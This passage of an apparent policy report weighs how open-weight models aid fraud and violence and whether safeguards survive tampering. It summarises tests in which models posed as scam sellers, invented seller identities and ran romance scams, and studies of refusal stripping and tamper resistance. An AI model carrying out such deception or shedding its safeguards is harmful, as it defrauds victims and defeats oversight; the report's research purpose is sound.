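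The prosecutors also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. Only a service, such as OpenAI or an inference provider, can do that. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff noticed the danger but the company told nobody, so reviewing conversations isn't enough. Workload is part of the problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Closed services therefore have an advantage over privately run models here, but so far they have used it less than they could.

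### Whether a refusal has ever prevented an attack

No study appears to have measured whether a model's refusal prevented an act of violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter attacked after more than 1,800 refusals, which shows that refusals mixed with compliance can fail. It doesn't show whether consistent refusal would have prevented the attack, and people who gave up after the first refusal never appear in the news. Mother Jones also describes a Texas teenager who spent hours imagining a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI decided not to contact the authorities, and the teenager isn't known to have hurt anyone. Neither case shows how the model's answers affected what the user did.

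An experiment to measure this would be unethical because it would give some dangerous people a model that helps them plan violence. It would also have to be very large. If one in 100,000 users who ask about violence went on to attack someone, and refusal halved that risk, researchers would need nearly five million such users in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

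A company could more easily answer smaller questions, such as how often refused users try again, how often they give up, and whether their later messages become more or less violent after different kinds of reply. OpenAI can evidently count its refusals to a single user, so it probably has most of the data. The developer of an open-weight model can't check any of this for people who run the model themselves.

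## How much do models help people commit fraud?

Unlike most violence, fraud takes a lot of labour, because somebody has to answer every message, keep the story consistent and judge when to ask for money. How much a model helps therefore depends mainly on how well and how cheaply it does that work.

A large criminal industry supplies this labour. In Southeast Asia, gangs hold trafficked workers in guarded compounds and force them to run scams. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man from southern India whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed online as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month.

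Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) to find out how the gangs divide the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust. The other 13% took over once a victim was ready to pay, managed the operation, ran its technology and laundered the money. Staff built trust mostly by sending text messages based on scripts, the kind of work a model does well.

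### What cheap conversation changes

A scam makes money when

p × g > c

where p is the share of people approached who pay, g is the average amount they pay, and c is the cost of talking to one person. Suppose g is $70. If each conversation takes $2 of a worker's time, one person in 35 has to pay. If a model holds the conversation for 0.4 cents, one in 17,500 is enough.

The cost of conversation affects whom scammers pursue. Gressel and colleagues report that gangs drop people early if those people have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts, because weeks of conversation are expensive. Some scammers deliberately send obviously dubious messages so that only the most trusting people will answer. If conversation cost almost nothing, a gang could afford to keep talking to everyone. Much of the harm from AI might therefore fall on people whom scammers now leave alone.

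The savings are limited. If all the staff in that Myanmar division cost the same, and a model did the work of the 87% for a tenth of the price, the wage bill would fall by 78%. It would fall by less if the managers earn more than the people they guard, as they surely do. A gang also needs accounts that platforms don't delete and a way to move stolen money, and a model that chats well doesn't provide either.

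### The free-furniture test

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tests whether current models will carry out a scam when simply asked. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, chose a small, common scam in which the seller offers free patio furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, following ordinary instructions that didn't contain the word "scam" or any trick for getting past refusals.

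Each model also played the buyer in its own conversations, using four types of buyer. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. The progressive buyer also wanted a delivery date and terms that didn't keep changing. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but could be reassured, for example by paying only half up front. The guarded buyer would pay only a seller they could find again, and wanted a full name, a phone number or a profile with some history. Each model held 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for a total of 1,200.

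The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), and half of these payments came by the third turn. When the seller played its role, the three easier buyers paid about 90% of the time and the guarded buyer paid about 20% of the time.

| Model | Weights | Payments in 120 conversations | Payments by guarded buyers, out of 30 | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 104 | 15 | At most 0.1 cents |
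| GLM-5.3 | Open | 102 | 12 | At most 0.4 cents |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 99 | 19 | At most 3.8 cents |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 92 | 3 | At most 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 90 | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 89 | 1 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 78 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 58 | 0 | 3.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 25 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
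| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 0 | 0 | No payments |

The six open-weight models obtained payment in 544 of 720 conversations (76%), and the four closed models did so in 193 of 480 (40%). Among the closed models, Grok refused every time, while GPT obtained payment in 90 conversations, a higher count than two of the open-weight models had. Still, the open-weight model obtained more payments in 21 of the 24 possible pairings of one open-weight model with one closed model.

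With the three easier buyers, the gap is entirely due to Grok and Opus. GPT obtained payment in all 90 of those conversations, and again in all 30 when Squire let it reason for longer. With the guarded buyer, the closed models never obtained a payment and the open-weight models obtained 50. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM obtained 46 of those by making up an identity for the seller. The guarded buyer paid in all 16 conversations in which Kimi invented a phone number.

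So closed models were not reliably safer when the buyer was easy to persuade. They were safer when the scam required an outright lie.

### Protection without refusal

GPT and Sonnet never refused to play the seller, but they conceded payment on delivery in 59 of their 60 conversations with the guarded buyer. Opus refused or warned the buyer only seven times, but conceded payment on delivery in 88 conversations. Counting only refusals would put these three models level with Nemotron, which never refused but conceded only once.

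Muse, from Meta, was the only model that often warned the buyer. In 55 conversations, it stopped selling and gave a warning instead. In three more, it gave a warning but then went back to selling and got the money. In one of those cases the buyer, which was also Muse, treated the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions. Developers train models to distrust messages meant to change their behaviour midway, and a sincere warning is such a message.

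Squire recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money. According to Squire, FraudBench, another 2026 test of whether models will deceive people, grades a model's reply in a single exchange. Such a test is useful for detecting lies, but it would miss a seller who gives in only after the buyer has objected twice.

Models that recognized a possible scam often went ahead anyway. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages treated the deal as a possible scam, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. Sonnet was the seller in 65 of those 133. The models' reasoning tended to focus on whether they were being honest, and rarely on what the buyer could lose. In one conversation, Sonnet's reasoning included the words "I do intend to deliver", although Sonnet had no furniture.

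### How far to trust the result

The seller was never told that the furniture didn't exist. It was told to discourage collection and refuse cash, which is suspicious, but a careless seller with a real patio set might do the same. Some models may therefore not have recognized the scam. The 61% measures how often models will carry out a scam described innocently, as a sensible fraudster would describe it, rather than how often they will carry out one they recognize as a scam.

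A bigger weakness is that the same model played both buyer and seller. If GPT is a stubborn buyer, it will also look like a harmless seller, and the test can't separate the two effects. Squire suggests that future tests use the same buyer for every seller. The buyers were also set up to want the furniture, and their instructions mentioned a simulation, so how often they paid doesn't show how many people would pay.

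Opus's good result may slightly overstate how well it would behave outside a test, because it suspected a test in 38 conversations, more than any other model. Sometimes this was because one of the seller's payment addresses was plainly fictional.

The cost figures don't depend much on any of this. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, including the buyer's side, which a real scammer wouldn't have to pay for. Even Opus cost only 13 cents per payment, against a fee of $35 or $70. The difference in price is so small that someone choosing a model for this scam would care mainly about which ones comply.

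The scammer also wouldn't need a leading model. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a single powerful graphics processor, and it obtained payment from 88 of its 90 easier buyers. A fraudster can therefore have complete privacy and still use a model that sells competently, at least in short conversations with trusting people.

### Romance scams run by agents

Romance scams take longer and steal more. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested whether an AI agent could run one for less than a scam centre spends on workers. They built an artificial online world with a dating service, a social network and email. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers ran 19 models ten times each, and in 21 of the 190 runs (11%) the agent emailed its target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment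 details.

All 21 successes came from open-weight models. The leading closed models generally stopped earlier because of their safety training, and very small models couldn't complete all the steps. Medium-sized open-weight models could complete them and didn't refuse. The overall success rate of 11% includes the models that refused and those that weren't capable enough, so a scammer who picked the best model for the job would succeed more often.

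No closed model completed the romance scam, though GPT and Sonnet took many delivery fees in Squire's test, probably because the models had more context in the romance test. A delivery fee is an ordinary request, and one short chat about patio furniture contains little proof of fraud. An agent running a romance scam works through the whole sequence, from the dating profile to the request for money, and it's hard to find an innocent reading of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the context to recognise fraud therefore fits the furniture test well but the romance test badly.

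There are other possible reasons. The two tests used different models and instructions, and an agent that must operate three services has many more chances to stop than a seller who finishes in three messages. The researchers also did not try to get past refusals, but a determined scammer would.

Successful runs cost about 20 cents on average, and all runs together averaged about 30 cents. Even if a scammer paid for all 190 runs to get those 21 requests, each request would cost about $2.70. Francis and colleagues conclude that suitable open-weight models could cut a scam's costs by more than 90%.

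That saving is less certain than the models' willingness to help. The test used short conversations with targets programmed to cooperate, while a real courtship takes weeks. Scam workers also cost very little. If a compound spends $20 a day on each worker, and each worker chats with 100 people, the cost is 20 cents per person per day, or $6 for a month. An agent might well cost less than $6, but this test can't show how much less.

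### Experiments with people

Neither test involved a human victim. Gressel and colleagues ran a test that came closer. They told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week getting to know two people over WhatsApp. One was a person trained in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that used two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a plan based on real scam scripts but kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform.

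The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "almost addictive".

In a group of 22, those percentages mean ten people and four. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, who lacked a professional scammer's experience and were not working under guard. The study is good evidence that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week without being detected, but weaker evidence that models do this better than real scammers.

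Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested a shorter deception, spear phishing, which means sending an email tailored to one person to get them to click a harmful link. They divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself also got 54%, and adding human help raised the figure only to 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the three higher figures are effectively the same. Filters and banks may still stop the theft after someone clicks, but the AI system matched the experts at researching and writing the emails, which is the part of the job that takes them longest.

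The experiments suggest that AI helps scammers mainly by letting them run more scams. Models communicate with targets about as well as people do, for far less money than an expert would charge. The models in both experiments with human participants were closed and are now old, so a scammer can probably download an open-weight model that is at least as persuasive today.

### What scammers use now

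Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards. All 34 used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to make messages more fluent, to translate, and to draft replies from the conversation so far. Thirty said they reached it through software that disguises a user's location. None described a gang that had automated a whole scam. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model.

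Their managers had forbidden Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. The managers were probably thinking of Chinese apps, since a model run on the gang's own computers wouldn't send data to any government. If so, they either hadn't considered downloading weights or didn't think it worth the trouble.

Other investigators have found the same preference for American closed models. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS with the Associated Press, found that obscure companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam compounds. Fox LA's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini were the main ones. Koorimannil used this kind of software, which works in dozens of languages, writes automatic replies and lets managers monitor their workers. The Associated Press's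 *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that scammers who bought such tools took in tens of millions of dollars. They would have made some of that money without AI, but nobody has worked out how much.

AI companies do act against fraud on their services. OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings. It also banned the accounts of a scam network that had advertised jobs in Cambodia and may have dealt with hundreds of targets. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* cites Anthropic on a larger case, in which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. A ban hinders a gang, but only modestly if the gang can open another account.

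Much of this work is hard for any model to refuse. In another case OpenAI describes, scammers commented on their targets' social media posts, usually about golf, then moved to private messages and finally to a fraudulent investment.

Three popular filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, also failed to flag any of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them. This matters for open-weight models too, because an inference provider that wanted to stop scammers would probably start with filters like these. The provider would do better to look for patterns across an account, such as one customer carrying on hundreds of similar romantic conversations at once.

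### What official figures can show

Fraud causes enormous losses. The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, or about $21,000 each, according to data cited by ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. If each payment were that large, one payment for every 7,000 or so transfer requests would cover the $2.70 that each request cost in the romance test. Losses to romance scams rose 38% in a year, according to KSL. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) cites estimates of more than $1 trillion for all scams and frauds worldwide in 2024.

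These totals include scams run without any AI, so they don't measure how much AI added. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) reports an FBI warning that criminals use generative AI "to commit fraud on a larger scale". That is a reasonable judgement from people who see many cases, but it isn't a measurement. A victim seldom knows whether a person or a model wrote the messages, and in many compounds both do.

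The 38% increase could also have other causes, such as more scam compounds, more reporting or a rise in the price of cryptocurrency. Police could learn more by examining the computers they seize in raids and recording which models the gangs used and for what. That would also reveal any downloaded models.

### Services sold to criminals

Some sellers offer criminals a model that won't refuse. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found one advertised on a hacking forum in August 2026. Subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. The seller claimed to have built the model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

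Sophos points out that a seller would prefer open weights because a service that depends on tricking ChatGPT or Claude may stop working when the company fixes the weakness, and no company can make such a fix to a model the seller holds. Buying the service also saves criminals from having to set up a model themselves. But Sophos tested the service by asking for malicious software, so the result is weak evidence about whether fraudsters were buying it.

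In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the wider trade in models without refusals. They searched three underground forums and found 32 listings, mostly for erotic role play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were also teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal services. The researchers also examined 188 ordinary web applications and found that 52 ran on models without refusals, again mainly for sexual content, uncensored chat and hacking.

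Lin and colleagues chose four activities to study in detail because the applications they had found offered them. Fraud was not among the four, which may mean that fraudsters weren't the main customers, though a scam gang has no reason to list its private tools in a public directory. An earlier study that they cite did find fraud among 212 malicious applications, which relied on eight underlying models and offered phishing emails and fake websites, among other things.

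It makes sense that fraudsters buy less access to unrestricted models than hackers do. A request for malicious code is obviously suspect, so hackers meet refusals and will pay to avoid them. A scammer who wants a letter translated into good Portuguese can get it from ChatGPT, because the request looks ordinary.

### How much of the demand open weights serve

Open-weight models now seem to meet a small part of fraudsters' demand for AI. In the best-documented cases, scammers used closed models, mainly ChatGPT. This evidence is better than that for violence because Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked inside the scam compounds, and Koorimannil brought out his own records. Neither the interviewees nor Koorimannil would have had a reason to leave out a downloaded model they had seen.

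But they might not have seen one, because most of the people interviewed were low-level workers who knew the software they used and not necessarily what their employers' AI specialists were trying out. The interviews also covered only one region and ended in 2025, before the current open-weight models existed. "Small" is therefore a fair description of how much models helped the compounds in Southeast Asia up to 2025, but more of a guess for anyone else.

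Gangs may turn to open-weight models as they change what they ask models to do. A worker who copies messages into ChatGPT makes requests that look harmless, and closed services will keep fulfilling most of them. A gang that wants to replace the worker has to give a model the whole job, which some open-weight models would finish in the romance test but closed models wouldn't. The cost barrier that insiders described is also falling, and police raids on compounds give gangs another reason to use fewer people.

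If fully automated romance scams become common, open-weight models will probably run most of them. Open-weight models have less of an advantage in small scams like the delivery fee, because GPT and Sonnet took a trusting buyer's money almost as readily. A closed-model company could stop this by training its models to consider what the buyer stands to lose, and it could also watch for accounts that sell the same item hundreds of times. But almost all fraudsters refused by one open-weight model can presumably already get equally good help elsewhere, since open-weight models from five developers each took payment in at least 89 of 120 conversations.

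## Can refusal, or ignorance, be made to last in published weights?

Anyone with a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training quickly and cheaply. A developer who wants a safeguard to last after publication therefore needs refusals that are much harder to remove, or a model trained without the knowledge an offender would want. Researchers have tried both, mostly with biological weapons in mind, and their results apply only partly to murder and fraud.

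### Why ordinary refusals are shallow

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests that look harmful, but leaves in place the knowledge and skill it would have used to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe such training as a thin "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities. Someone can therefore get the model to answer again by removing the refusals, without teaching it anything dangerous.

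In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the published model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that a private copy without refusals, which had also had extra training in biology, beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Some of that gain came from the extra training, but the published model's zero did not measure its knowledge.

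### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this difference into a number. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying two shares:

Dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that the model gets right. The questions are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is how much accuracy multiplied by compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards.

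Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. In a stripped copy, accuracy is still 60% but compliance rises to 95%, so the score is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference, 0.54, and is due entirely to the higher compliance.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models. Most of the originals complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests and the stripped copies with up to 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion), so the gap between the originals and the stripped copies grew with size, as it did in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

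With their safeguards on, most of the Llama models scored about equally low, regardless of size. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish could conclude that its largest model was no more dangerous than its smallest.

The measure is crude. A model that guessed among four answers would get a quarter of them right. After a correction for guessing, the smallest Llama model's 55% accuracy means it knew about 40% of the material, while the largest knew about 80%, so knowledge grew more steeply with size than the raw figures suggest. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones about similar subjects. If it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, the product overstates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

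Making refusals last is useful only for requests that the model already refuses, so the same arithmetic gives different results for violence and fraud. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, stripped models complied far more often than ordinary ones, so the gap for violence is wide. For a small fraud it may be close to zero. Nvidia's Nemotron never refused to play the dishonest seller in Squire's free-furniture test, so removing its refusals would not have helped a fraudster.

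### Training a model to withstand tampering

The best-known attempt to make a safeguard last is a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the developer attack its own model over and over during training, and adjust the weights each time so that the next attack would achieve less. Training always works by pushing down a number called the loss, which is high when the model does badly at whatever the trainer wants. TAR pushes down a sum of two losses:

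a × (average loss after a simulated attack) + b × (loss on harmless text)

The first part is low when the model is still safe after somebody has tampered with it, and the second is low when the model is still useful. The numbers a and b set how much each part counts. When the aim was to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, the researchers set a to 4 and b to 1. The training then ran as follows:

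1. The researchers took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and gave it an ordinary safeguard that suppressed the hazardous knowledge.
2. They simulated an attack, which consisted of 64 short steps of training meant to bring the knowledge back.
3. They measured how far the attacked version had recovered.
4. They changed the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked version recover less.
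5. In the same update, they trained the model on harmless text and penalised any drift in how it processed that text internally.
6. They repeated this 750 times with a variety of attacks.

Step 4 uses a shortcut, because calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights affects the end of a whole attack would take a great deal of computation. The researchers treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, worked out the correction for the attacked version, and applied that correction to the original.

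The choice of loss in step 3 mattered a good deal. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, the model learned to make the first few steps of an attack go extremely badly, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding the attacked version for spreading its guesses widely over the possible next words worked better, and attacks then made little progress at any stage.

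Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, on average | Best rival defence after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
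| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4% |

In biosecurity, the attacks restored only about a seventh of the undefended model's knowledge, measured as accuracy above guessing. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, a loss of more than a quarter of the model's general knowledge by the same measure. Few developers would accept that loss in a product. Two of the 28 attacks also still worked, both of a kind that needs less computing power.

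TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, 72.5% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded with an ordinary Llama 3 model, and 63.9% succeeded with the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's rating for ordinary conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal result is more relevant to murder and fraud, where a developer has to rely on refusal because it can't remove the knowledge, and it suggests that TAR would offer little protection against those crimes.

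### What later tests found

Developers of a defence seldom test it as hard as an attacker would. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report that the defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer.

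Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. TAR did best among the defended versions of Llama 3, but it lowered the worst score only from 0.88 to 0.76. It also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 8 of those 27 points were lost to answers in the wrong format, and the rest to wrong answers.

The researchers also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss in the model's ability. Most of this work used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. In a few trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to compromise as the small ones, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

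The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the length of the attack and made only 2% of its training data harmful, one carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help prevent accidents, though it wouldn't stop a person who removes the refusals on purpose. A hospital that trains a model on its own harmless records may weaken its refusals without meaning to, and Hossain and colleagues found that harmless retraining raised harmfulness scores.

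All of these defences are designed to stop an attacker who retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested cheaper tampering that involves no training. It tested an ordinary small model, one that its developers had trained for safety from the start, and one with a safeguard meant to make the model useless if somebody retrained it for harm. All three gave far more harmful answers after the tampering. The third model's safeguard didn't prevent this because only retraining triggers it. The paper recommends that developers test for every level of tampering before release. This fits the demand for published tests, although the results would often be embarrassing.

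Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make tampering sufficiently costly. Cost is a weak barrier when one person can pay to strip a model and then share the copy with everyone. If a new defence raised the cost of stripping a model from $100 to $10,000, and 20,000 people used the stripped copy, that would be 50 cents each. Such a defence could still deter someone who wants a stripped copy of an obscure model, and it might delay the first stripped copy of a popular one. It would make a lasting difference only if nobody willing to share a stripped copy could afford to make one.

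### What stripping does to the model

Tampering can damage a model's other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues asked stripped Llama models harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. After one kind of stripping, the answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original model's. Multiple-choice tests didn't reveal this loss, perhaps because picking the right letter takes less skill than writing a good answer.

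In the most extreme case that Hossain and colleagues report, an attack aimed only at making an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model comply cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%. The altered model was very willing to answer, but much of what it wrote would have been wrong. Counting compliant answers can therefore overstate the danger of a model stripped of its refusals.

This gives some protection against clumsy work, especially since a beginner may not notice that an answer is wrong. Someone who follows a flawed bomb plan may fail, or may hurt people other than the intended targets. For a fraudster, a model stripped of its refusals that can't keep a story consistent might be less useful than an ordinary model that needs carefully worded prompts.

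But stripping out refusal doesn't always damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that another method left the quality of answers almost unchanged, and that the losses from the more damaging method shrank as models grew. OpenAI also brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. Someone who tests their stripped copies can discard the damaged ones and share a good one, so the risk of damage probably does least to prevent misuse of the large, capable models that cause the most worry.

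### Removing knowledge after the model has learned it

If refusals can't last, a developer can try to make sure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, so that a copy stripped of its refusals can't provide any. One method, called unlearning, trains a finished model until it can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject.

Unlearning works well until someone tampers with the model. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, one leading method cut accuracy on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, and barely affected other subjects. After tampering attacks, accuracy averaged 57.7%, which restored more than 70% of the model's original margin over guessing. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed unlearning.

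A model could not learn that much biology from 100 examples, so the knowledge must still have been in the model, and unlearning had only made it hard to reach. Unlearning therefore has the same weakness as refusal training, since developers apply both after the model has learned the material.

### Never teaching it in the first place

Data filtering avoids this problem by removing dangerous material before the model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch to test whether the resulting ignorance would last. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text from which a filter had removed biology that might help someone make a weapon.

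The filter could work in two stages. A program first searched each candidate training document for terms on a blocklist, which another model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92% of the candidates contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model trained on expert-labelled examples could then judge which of the rest were hazardous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main collection, including a good deal of harmless science.

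The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than any model whose safeguard was added after training. They also stayed ignorant after retraining on harmless text, though the same retraining quickly undid the main rival defence.

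The attack that failed took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and the researchers admit that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. Another team had spent more than $200,000 building the dataset they used and its tests, and that dataset contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. A terrorist group would need the dangerous material itself and people who could recognise it.

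Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given later, which is an important weakness. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. Adding a defence that scrambled the model's internal processing of hazardous text helped, but no defence held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing if the model can explain fifty papers and fit them together.

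They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that a wrong answer would be harder to replace than no answer. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

The main reservation is that these models were small and couldn't compete with the leading ones. A much larger model might infer more of the missing material from what remained. The tests of the small models' knowledge also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions.

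Filtering out only some of the hazardous data may not work at all. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology collections. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology. Presumably a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success depends on how developers do it. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro will be one test of that.

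### What a filter would have to delete

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering the training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of it, but doubt that it works for propensities, such as writing insults or going along with a harmful request, which don't depend on any particular fact. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that filtering seems better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. Murder and fraud are mostly the kind of harm that filtering seems less able to prevent.

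Suppose a developer wants a model that can't write the email used in invoice fraud, where somebody poses as a supplier and asks a bookkeeper to pay into a new account. Of the 100 million documents in the training data, perhaps 20,000 discuss this fraud, and most of those are bank warnings, news reports and training material for bookkeepers. The developer can delete them all and lose only 0.02% of the data.

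The model could still write the email. Another 2 million documents might be ordinary letters about invoices, due dates and changes of bank details, and a good fraudulent email looks just like them. Deleting those too would make the model much less useful to an honest accounts department. Even then, it could probably write a convincing email once the fraudster explained the purpose, because it would have learned polite business writing from the rest of its training data.

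This second filter removes about 2% of the documents, less than a quarter of the share that O'Brien and colleagues removed without visible harm. The difficulty therefore lies in which documents must be removed rather than how many.

The first filter might make matters worse. A model that has never read a warning about invoice fraud is less likely to recognise the fraud, and so less likely to refuse the fraudster or alert the bookkeeper. O'Brien and colleagues cite some evidence for this concern from two teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these teams' models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had read such text.

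A fraudster can also give the model whatever information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied already gave their workers scripts, and a manager could routinely put the same scripts in a model's prompt.

Murder raises the same problem. To stop a model from helping someone plan to kill a former partner, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of maps, timetables, people's weekday morning routines and how to keep a secret, all of which it would also need to help plan a surprise party. Encouragement is even harder to filter, because a model that can reassure a nervous student can also encourage someone who is hesitating to kill.

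Some violence does depend on narrow technical knowledge, such as how to make explosives or rare poisons. Filtering could help more there, because fewer people could supply the missing knowledge themselves. But much of the chemistry is also useful in mining, farming and medicine. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far is better for removing whole scientific fields than for removing small topics within them. A developer who deleted only the pages on explosives might not remove enough, and few developers would want to delete all of chemistry.

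### Teaching refusal from the beginning

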